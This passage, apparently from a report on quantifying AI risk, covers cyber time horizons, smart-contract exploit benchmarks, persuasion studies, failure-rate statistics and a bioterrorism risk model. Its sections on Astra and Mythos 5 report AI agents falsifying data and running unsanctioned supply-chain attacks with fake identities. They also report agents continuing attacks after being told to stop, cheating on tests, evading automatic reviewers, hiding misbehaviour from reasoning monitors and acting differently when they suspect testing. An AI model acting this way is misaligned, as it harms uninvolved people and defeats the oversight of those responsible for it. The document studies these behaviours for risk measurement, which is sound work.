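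The rapid growth is well supported. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and the Institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, but at 50% reliability and on different tasks, so that figure is not comparable with the Institute's 16 minutes.

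The length of the newest models' horizons is far less certain than the trend. The Institute has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after the Institute lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model passes the longest tasks every time, the Institute cannot tell where the model's success rate would start to fall. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the Institute cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but results under it understate what an attacker could do, since attackers have no reason to stop there.

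The human times are another source of error. The Institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every estimate were 50% too high, every horizon would be too long by a similar proportion, but the doubling time would barely change. If only the estimates for long tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it is.

Time horizons help show how quickly a dangerous ability develops, and the same tests can show how quickly it spreads. The AI Security Institute has used its narrow cyber tasks and ranges to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and smaller for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer that restricts a model can use such a gap as a rough estimate of how long the restriction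 will matter.

But working time doesn't measure damage. Ten minutes of work attacking a hospital could do far more harm than a week of work attacking a hobbyist's website.

### Benchmarks that count money

Some benchmarks try to measure damage directly by scoring models in dollars. Most of them use smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) without human involvement. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains why these programs suit such tests. The same starting conditions and transactions always produce the same result, so researchers can copy the ledger as it stood on a past date, let a model attack the copy and add up the funds it steals. Real thefts from smart contracts are often instant and irreversible, so the simulation leaves out less of a real attack than it would for most software.

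In a project for MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model has 60 minutes per contract and succeeds if it increases its balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers convert this gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. They also tested two models on recently created contracts with no known flaws.

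| Targets | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| All 405 contracts, ten models combined | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, three models combined | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws | 2 (0.07%) | $3,694 |

The second row is more reliable than the first, because models may have read about the older thefts during training.

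Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about how much they can steal. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking everything that shared the same flaw. A success rate would count these as equal. This is a good reason to report dollars, but the total depends heavily on two contracts, which account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 average about $22,000 each.

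Xiao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount stolen, which depended mostly on how much money the contract held, so dollars are a poor measure of skill. Over about a year, the success rate on the recent thefts rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while the amount stolen rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The researchers calculate that the amount stolen doubled every 1.3 months, but much of that growth probably reflects when models first managed to exploit the richest contracts. They computed the interval for this trend by resampling the models but not the contracts, so it does not show how much the trend might change with other contracts.

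*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could both exploit and repair flaws, using 541 real incidents. Its incidents come from the same public collection as SCONE-bench's, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence about how often real contracts are vulnerable.

Bug bounties, which organisations pay to people who report or fix flaws, are another source of prices. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 bounties worth $10 to $30,485 from 25 real systems. It reported that eight AI agents found flaws worth a total of $9,700 and fixed flaws worth $69,508. These totals count a bounty once for each agent that earned it, although an organisation would pay it only once. The best agent at finding flaws found $3,720 worth, and the best at fixing them fixed $14,422 worth. These agents are now well over a year old.

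One agent fixed 50% of the flaws, worth $4,420, and another fixed 60%, worth $11,285, so the gap between them is much larger in dollars than in percentages. A higher dollar figure on BountyBench is better because it measures help to defenders. The benchmark also includes attack tasks, but the researchers put no price on them because the harm from attacks is harder to quantify.

### Why simulated dollars are not expected losses

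Xiao and colleagues call their $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound" for the economic harm these capabilities could enable. It is a lower bound on what the models could take in a simulation, but not on expected losses. Every target in SCONE-bench had a flaw that someone had already exploited, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the profit from an attack impossible to calculate. When they scanned new contracts without requiring a past exploit, the models found funds they could steal in 2 of 2,849.

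The cost of running the model removed most of even that gain. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476 and its two finds were worth $3,694, for a profit of $218 before other expenses. A 7% rise in the price of the model would have wiped that out. But the margin could soon grow, because the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell by as much, the same two finds would yield a profit of about $2,650.

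Money can also be stolen only once, and both attackers and defenders are looking for the flaws that expose it. An anonymous security researcher rescued the funds at risk from the first flaw. Four days after the models found the second flaw, a real attacker independently found it and took about $1,000. If ten criminals ran the same model on the same contracts, they would compete for the same $3,694. The sum also depends on timing, since the first flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June.

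Finally, the benchmark has no baseline. People robbed all 405 contracts without the models under test, so those losses would have happened anyway. A model adds to them only if it enables thefts that people would not have carried out, or larger ones. A rough formula for the extra loss is

attempts × chance of success against live defences × average loss − losses that would have happened anyway.

SCONE-bench helps estimate the chance of success and the average loss, but not the other two quantities. The result could also be higher than the simulated figure, because victims of ordinary cyber attacks pay for repairs and lose business, on top of what the attacker takes. National estimates of cyber losses include some of these costs, but benchmark designers leave them out.

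### Measuring shifts in opinion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. In three of its four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy statements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with a human persuader, with a leading AI model or, as a control, with an AI about something non-political. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

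| Human persuaders | Shift caused by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The shifts are relative to the control conversation, and each has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 2 points. AI was more persuasive than every human group, but its lead over ordinary workers was twice its lead over coached debaters. The claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which humans it was compared with.

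The AI's lead also depends on the medium. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result without those limits is relevant to chatbots that persuade people in writing, but it may not apply to phone calls or meetings.

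An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points or that 13 people in 100 moved from 0 to 100, and these could have very different effects on a vote. Opinions can also move back. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months for the others. The effects had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders.

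### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence (95% interval 6.4 to 15.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

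Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this result by saying that AI was nearly three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. The ratio also compares gains over the control group, not total donations. If the control group gave an average of 40 pence (an invented figure), the original results would mean average donations of 57 pence with AI and 46 pence with canvassers, a ratio of 1.2.

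In these experiments, the AI did better than canvassers at changing both opinions and donations. But systems can rank differently depending on whether opinions or actions are measured. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, when they asked UK adults to sign real petitions. Signing meant visiting a separate website and submitting a name and email address. When the researchers told models to rely on information about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points.

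A second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised them by 23.7 points. This is probably because opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Opinion shifts are therefore the better unit when the threat is someone winning over opponents, and actions are better when it is someone mobilising sympathisers.

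The researchers report no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, with coefficients of 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies. There are too few conditions to establish that the two are unrelated, since the first result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.55. Even so, the results show that nobody should assume the system that changes opinions most will also change behaviour most.

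A donation has clear advantages as a unit because it is a real action, it costs the participant money, and zero pence means that the participant gave nothing. But it is a proxy for harmful persuasion, and in some ways a weak one. Giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity is easy, and most people approve of it. A victim of fraud loses much more, and a person being urged towards violence has strong reasons to refuse. The £1 limit also hides any difference between a persuader who could have obtained £1 and one who could have obtained £1,000. The result is good evidence that AI can get people to act when the stakes are low, but weak evidence about how many would hand over their savings.

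Participants were also paid for their attention. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes, but outside a study most people would probably ignore a stranger's message or leave much sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a campaign reaches can matter more than how persuasive each message is. The effect per conversation therefore has to be multiplied by exposure, which neither experiment measured. The effect may also be brief, because the researchers could no longer detect it when they offered participants a new £1 bonus in the follow-up survey.

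### Comparing the units

Cyber units are cheaper to use than persuasion units because testers can run a new model on an existing range or benchmark without recruiting anyone, while each new persuasion result needs hundreds or thousands of participants. All six units can be gamed to some extent. Testers can lower a cyber result by allowing fewer tokens, and including one contract that holds a lot of money can greatly change a total in dollars. In persuasion studies, the choice of human comparison group can double the AI's lead, though the amount of money participants give away is harder to manipulate. In this table of rough ratings, "high" is always good, so a high rating for cost and speed means cheap and fast.

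| Unit | Relevance to harm | Precision | Comparability | Cost and speed | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a simulated attack | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Full completions of a simulated attack | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Time horizon | Low | Medium, but low for the newest models | High | High | Medium |
| Simulated dollars | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
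| Shift in opinion | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Donations or signatures | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

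## Turning a model's failure rate into expected incidents

A model can cause harm even when nobody using it intends any. A chatbot may tell a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and an agent asked to tidy a database may delete records it had no permission to touch. Such failures may be rare, but a popular model handles so many uses that rare failures add up. (Deliberate attackers need a different calculation, because they choose when and how often to try.)

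### The basic calculation

Expected incidents = exposure × probability of failure per use × probability that a failure causes harm.

In a fictional example, people ask a model 50 million questions about medicines in a year. Testers find dangerous errors in 20 of 10,000 answers, or 0.2%. Doctors estimate that one such error in 500 injures someone, because most people read the packet or ask a pharmacist. At these rates, the model would make 100,000 dangerous errors a year, which would injure 200 people.

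Because of chance variation in the test, the number of injuries could be anywhere from about 120 to 310. The doctors' estimate of how often an error injures someone affects the total far more. If one error in 100 does, the total is 1,000, and if one in 5,000 does, it is 20. Analysts also have to subtract the baseline, which here is the injuries people would have suffered anyway by following bad advice from a website.

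Developers can estimate exposure from usage logs, but they should count only relevant uses, in the same unit as the failure rate. For example, they should multiply a failure rate per answer by the number of relevant answers, not the number of users. Exposure can also change with the model. If a new version fails half as often but people use it three times as much, incidents rise by 50%.

The failure probability comes from tests or from samples of real use, and another language model often does the grading. When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 0.05% of answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of safe answers. It flags about 0.145% of all answers, and fewer than a third of the flags are real. Analysts who know the grader's error rates can correct for this:

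true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate).

The probability of harm is usually the hardest term to estimate. Researchers can follow up known failures to see who was hurt. For agents, they can repeat a failure in a copy of the system and see whether backups, access limits or human reviewers prevent the damage. Otherwise they have to rely on expert judgement. If testers measured the failure rate with safeguards switched off, the probability of harm must also include the chance that the safeguards fail.

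### What no failures can rule out

Testers often find no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/n.

| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a million comparable uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
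| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The true number of failures could be lower than the upper bound, or even zero, but a model that fails 3,000 times in a million uses could also pass all 1,000 tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a failure that a small test would probably have missed. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

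The bound also assumes the tests are independent. A set of 1,000 tests may consist of 100 prompts with ten runs each. If a model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the ten runs provide no more information than one, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. With k runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same prompt, n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, these 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 357 independent ones.

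Failures also cluster outside planned tests. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The Institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Across all models, 8% of runs went wrong and there were 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs, but neither figure describes any particular model.

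Clustering changes when incidents happen, but not their expected number. When failures occur slowly and steadily, a developer has time to find the cause, but an update that breaks a common task may cause thousands in a day.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour on one try its elicitation probability. If pᵢ is this chance for prompt i, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is

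1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few prompts can account for most of the risk. Imagine a million prompts, of which 100 produce a failure half the time and the rest never do. The developer should expect 50 failures, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing all 100 dangerous ones.

Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how dangerous the worst prompts will be from the most dangerous ones in a small sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives an elicitation probability of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000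 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

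A factor of ten is a wide margin, but still useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that nothing went wrong in 1,000 tests. However, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and more sampling cannot correct a test that leaves out the situations in which a model fails.

### Why test prompts differ from real use

Testers usually choose difficult cases because easy ones rarely reveal failures. OpenAI built several of its safety tests from conversations its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The system card and the AI Security Institute's work give very different failure rates for the same two models.

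| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted system during a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacked outside software in the Institute's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Received a serious flag on a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

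Sol's highest rate is more than 400 times its lowest. Multiplying 64% by the number of tasks Sol performs in a year would greatly overestimate its failures, because most office tasks never involve such a warning. Each rate is the probability of a failure in a particular situation, so a forecast also needs the probability of that situation. Astra did better than Sol on every test except the Institute's, so a low failure rate on one test of staying within bounds is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

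### The September 2026 Astra result

The AI Security Institute designed its simulation after real incidents, including its own in July. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute put models in difficult cyber challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target uses, and nobody asked the models to carry one out. The testers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block such activity.

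Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% for pre-release Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's most serious actions included creating fake identities to deceive developers and trying to get malicious code into their projects. The Institute counted attempts to deliver the code even if the simulated developer blocked them.

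A company that ran 10,000 agents in exactly these conditions should expect about 2,920 such attempts from Astra or 630 from Sol. But the instructions for generating the scenarios described situations likely to produce an attack. That makes sense for finding a dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how often companies encounter those situations. The classifiers would probably also have stopped many of the attacks.

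The result also depends heavily on the wording of the task. The original instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. When the testers added that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had most often provoked them. An earlier round of testing, reported by OpenAI, found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. The Institute made its simulation more realistic after early testing, so the two rounds are not directly comparable. But two versions of one test gave rates of 12% and 29% for the same model, which is a good reason not to treat either rate as a property of the model alone.

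The rate could be too low because several runs ended while Astra was still trying to create an account, and longer runs might have produced more attacks. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, lowering the rate, but many companies run agents without anyone available to answer.

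Astra also often noticed signs that its environment was simulated. It may have attacked because it thought no real person would suffer, in which case the rate would overstate the danger. The result still matters because models can also mistake real people for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. With an additional section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

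A model can also behave better when it knows it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack. The Institute's rates could therefore be too high or too low as forecasts, and nobody knows by how much. The rates are still strong evidence that Astra can behave this way without a malicious user, which is enough to justify isolating and monitoring it during similar work.

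### Replaying real tasks

A sample of real use avoids much of this problem because it includes situations in roughly their real proportions. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Sol and Astra each write a new ending, with another model simulating the responses of any software they used. An automated monitor rated each ending for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

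Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 880 if the flags are independent. This estimate is much closer to a forecast than the Institute's 29.2%, but it covers use by OpenAI staff, whose tasks and permissions differ from outside customers'. OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety in public use.

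The monitor may also have missed failures. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning and reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Part of the apparent halving could therefore be due to the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's failures. False alarms would make the reduction look smaller than it was. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3 tasks in 10,000 for each model (an invented rate), about 16 of each model's flags would be false, and the true reduction would be nearer 70% than 53%.

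### Prevalence is not harm

Developers can also estimate what share of their users show a danger sign. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amounted to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

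These figures measure how many people may need a careful response, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Some people were already ill when they opened the app, and people in distress may be more likely than others to seek someone to talk to. A good response could lead a person to get help, a bad one could make things worse, and many responses may make no difference. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people and what would have happened to similar people without the model.

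Prevalence is still useful as an estimate of exposure. Suppose that 5% of the 560,000 people received a poor response and that 1% of those came to harm because of it. Then 280 people would be harmed in a week. Both percentages are invented, and estimating the real ones would be more useful than counting users in crisis more precisely.

The number of people who show signs in a year depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. A weekly figure of 560,000 would become 29 million a year if different people showed signs every week, but would stay at 560,000 if they were always the same people. The share also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

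### Weighting failures by severity

In an incident count, a misleading progress report and a deleted database each count as one. Analysts can instead multiply the number of failures at each level of severity by a weight and add the results. The choice of weights can change which system looks safer. Suppose one agent produces 1,000 minor failures and 2 serious ones, while another produces 500 minor failures and 6 serious ones. The second agent has the lower total if a serious failure counts as 100 minor ones, but the first does if it counts as 200.

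OpenAI's levels from 0 to 4 rank failures by severity, but nothing suggests that a level 3 failure is three times as bad as a level 1 failure, so the levels should not be used as weights. Where possible, analysts should estimate losses in hours, money or injuries. Otherwise they should publish the count at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

The worst severity level can dominate a severity-weighted total even when no failures have been observed at that level. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on the level 4 rate is about 55 per million tasks. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 136,000 flags at levels 1 and 2. If one level 4 failure were as bad as 10,000 of these minor ones, 55 level 4 failures would outweigh all the minor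 ones combined. A total that counts the worst level as zero can therefore look much more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

### What incident counts miss

Reported incidents are real events, but the record is incomplete. A patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and a company may not know that an AI agent caused a breach. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible; a less capable victim might never have noticed the break-in.

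Automated monitoring finds some incidents that people would miss, but a model's explanation can mislead the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which, according to Anthropic's analysis, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose failures that only they know about.

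The definition of an incident can change the count as much as under-reporting does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in a set of cyber tests. A count of all rule-breaking would include these cases, but a count of actions against outsiders would exclude most of them. Unclear blame can also change the count. OpenAI notes that in the July incident the Institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. An analyst who classed Sol's two unsanctioned actions as failures of the instructions would remove them from the model's record, although the people affected would be no better off.

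Comparing two independent lists of incidents can help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose journalists record 40 incidents and insurers record 30, with 12 on both lists. The insurers found 30% of the journalists' incidents. If they also found 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, of which the two lists together contain 58. This estimate is probably too low, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

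Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. If a new law raised the share of incidents that companies report from 20% to 40%, the recorded number would double even if the models were no more dangerous. To calculate a failure rate, analysts need the number of uses during the same period, which developers know but outsiders usually do not.

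## Converting capability results into expected deaths and damages

Developers can estimate accidents from usage logs, but no similar record exists of people planning attacks. To predict the harm from deliberate misuse, analysts have to estimate how many people could carry out an attack, what share of them would try, and how much damage each would do on average. A risk model multiplies these estimates together, once with the AI capability and once without it. The difference is the expected harm that the capability adds.

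### From attackers to losses

Analysts start with a scenario, which specifies a type of attacker, a target and a method. They then calculate

expected harm per year = capable people × share who try in a year × attempts per person × chance of success × average harm per success.

In a fictional example, 10,000 people could carry out a certain cyber attack, 1% of them try each year, and each of those who try makes two attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, losses come to $20 million a year. If an AI model triples the number of capable people and raises the success rate to 8%, losses rise by $76 million to $96 million. If it also doubled the share of capable people who try, losses would reach $192 million.

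SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has turned this structure into a six-step procedure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its researchers proceed as follows:

1. They choose scenarios that together represent a large part of the risk.
2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
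3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that might show how much a model changes each quantity.
5. Experts estimate the quantities again for attackers who have a model with a given score.
6. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

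The fifth step converts a benchmark score into a change in risk, and this conversion depends entirely on judgement. In an earlier pilot that SaferAI's researchers cite, Murray and colleagues (2025) used structured expert estimation to map scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to risk estimates. Analysts can apply such a mapping to each new model without reconvening the experts. But the mapping can be no better than the experts' understanding of what a score means for a real attacker, and it stops being useful once the benchmark is saturated.

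Few people know both AI and a particular threat well, so SaferAI is also trying out language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with human experts' answers. That comparison can show whether a model agrees with the experts, but not whether the estimates are accurate.

SaferAI has tested the procedure most extensively on cyber attacks, with harm measured in dollars. Its researchers also describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who measured how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. They used data from more than 12,000 real incidents and focused on steps that use at least 10% of an attacker's resources. Costs may be easier to measure than probabilities, but analysts still have to estimate how many more people would attack if attacks were cheaper in order to calculate expected losses.

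### A model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) analyses in detail a single scenario in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release an engineered virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares the present risk with the risk if AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that the share of science and engineering (STEM) graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. In the second, judges rate attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory, giving them an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 RAND study.

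The table shows Righetti's central estimates, with arrows where AI changes them. The fourth and last rows follow from the others by multiplication.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
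| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People capable of an attack | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Capable people who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Adding up the last row gives about one attempt every 120 years without the AI and one every 18 years with it. Righetti assumes that 20% of attempts start an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which also account for the uncertainty in each estimate, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

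People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attempts without AI, because they are much more likely to succeed. With AI, STEM graduates account for 60%, because there are so many of them. This shift is the main argument for running trials on novices, and it depends on the assumption that a small share of that very large group would be willing to attack.

The 10-point gain that a trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase in risk. If Righetti had changed only the success rate of STEM graduates, the annual probability would have risen to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumptions that the same AI would double the success rate of PhDs, raise other people's success rate tenfold, and make people without PhDs twice as willing to try. These assumptions are reasonable, since more people might attempt something that had become easier. But three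 of his reviewers considered raising the willingness figures and decided not to, one because it seemed too speculative. Leaving willingness unchanged would reduce the estimated risk with AI from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

The third row, by contrast, stays the same, so help with planning has no visible effect on the numbers. Righetti reasons that the few novices who can make a virus today must be unusually capable, and so are probably good at planning too. If AI let many more people make one, the average maker would be a worse planner, and he assumes AI's planning help would roughly cancel this out.

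The values in the third row are labelled in Righetti's summary tables as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations treat them as the share who would succeed. He also gives different values for STEM graduates: 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would raise the risk with AI to about 2.0%.

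The comparison assumes no safeguards and concerns a capability that AI systems in general might acquire. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model would have to subtract the harm attackers could already do with competing models, and account for safeguards that would stop some attackers.

### Two versions of the result

The research organisation GovAI published Righetti's report as a PDF, and its web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different figures.

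| | Web summary | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.15% → 1.0% |
| Added deaths per year | about 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Added damage per year | $120 billion | about $100 billion |
| Added deaths divided by added probability | 2.0 million per epidemic | 1.4 million per epidemic |
| Added damage divided by added deaths | $12 million per death | about $8 million per death |

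It is unclear which version is later. The PDF cites a paper from October 2025, so Righetti must have finished it that month or later. The summary has no date, but SaferAI's researchers quoted its wording in December 2025. The summary's two probabilities match the median estimates of the people who reviewed Righetti's report, but its death figure doesn't, since the reviewers' medians rose by only 6,000 deaths. The PDF is better to use because readers can trace its result to the inputs.

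The PDF's figures imply 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, well below the average of 2.5 million that Righetti uses as an input. Multiplying 2.5 million by the added probability gives about 21,000 deaths a year, not 12,000. The results differ probably because his headline figures are medians of his simulation results, while "expected deaths" normally means the average, which can be much higher.

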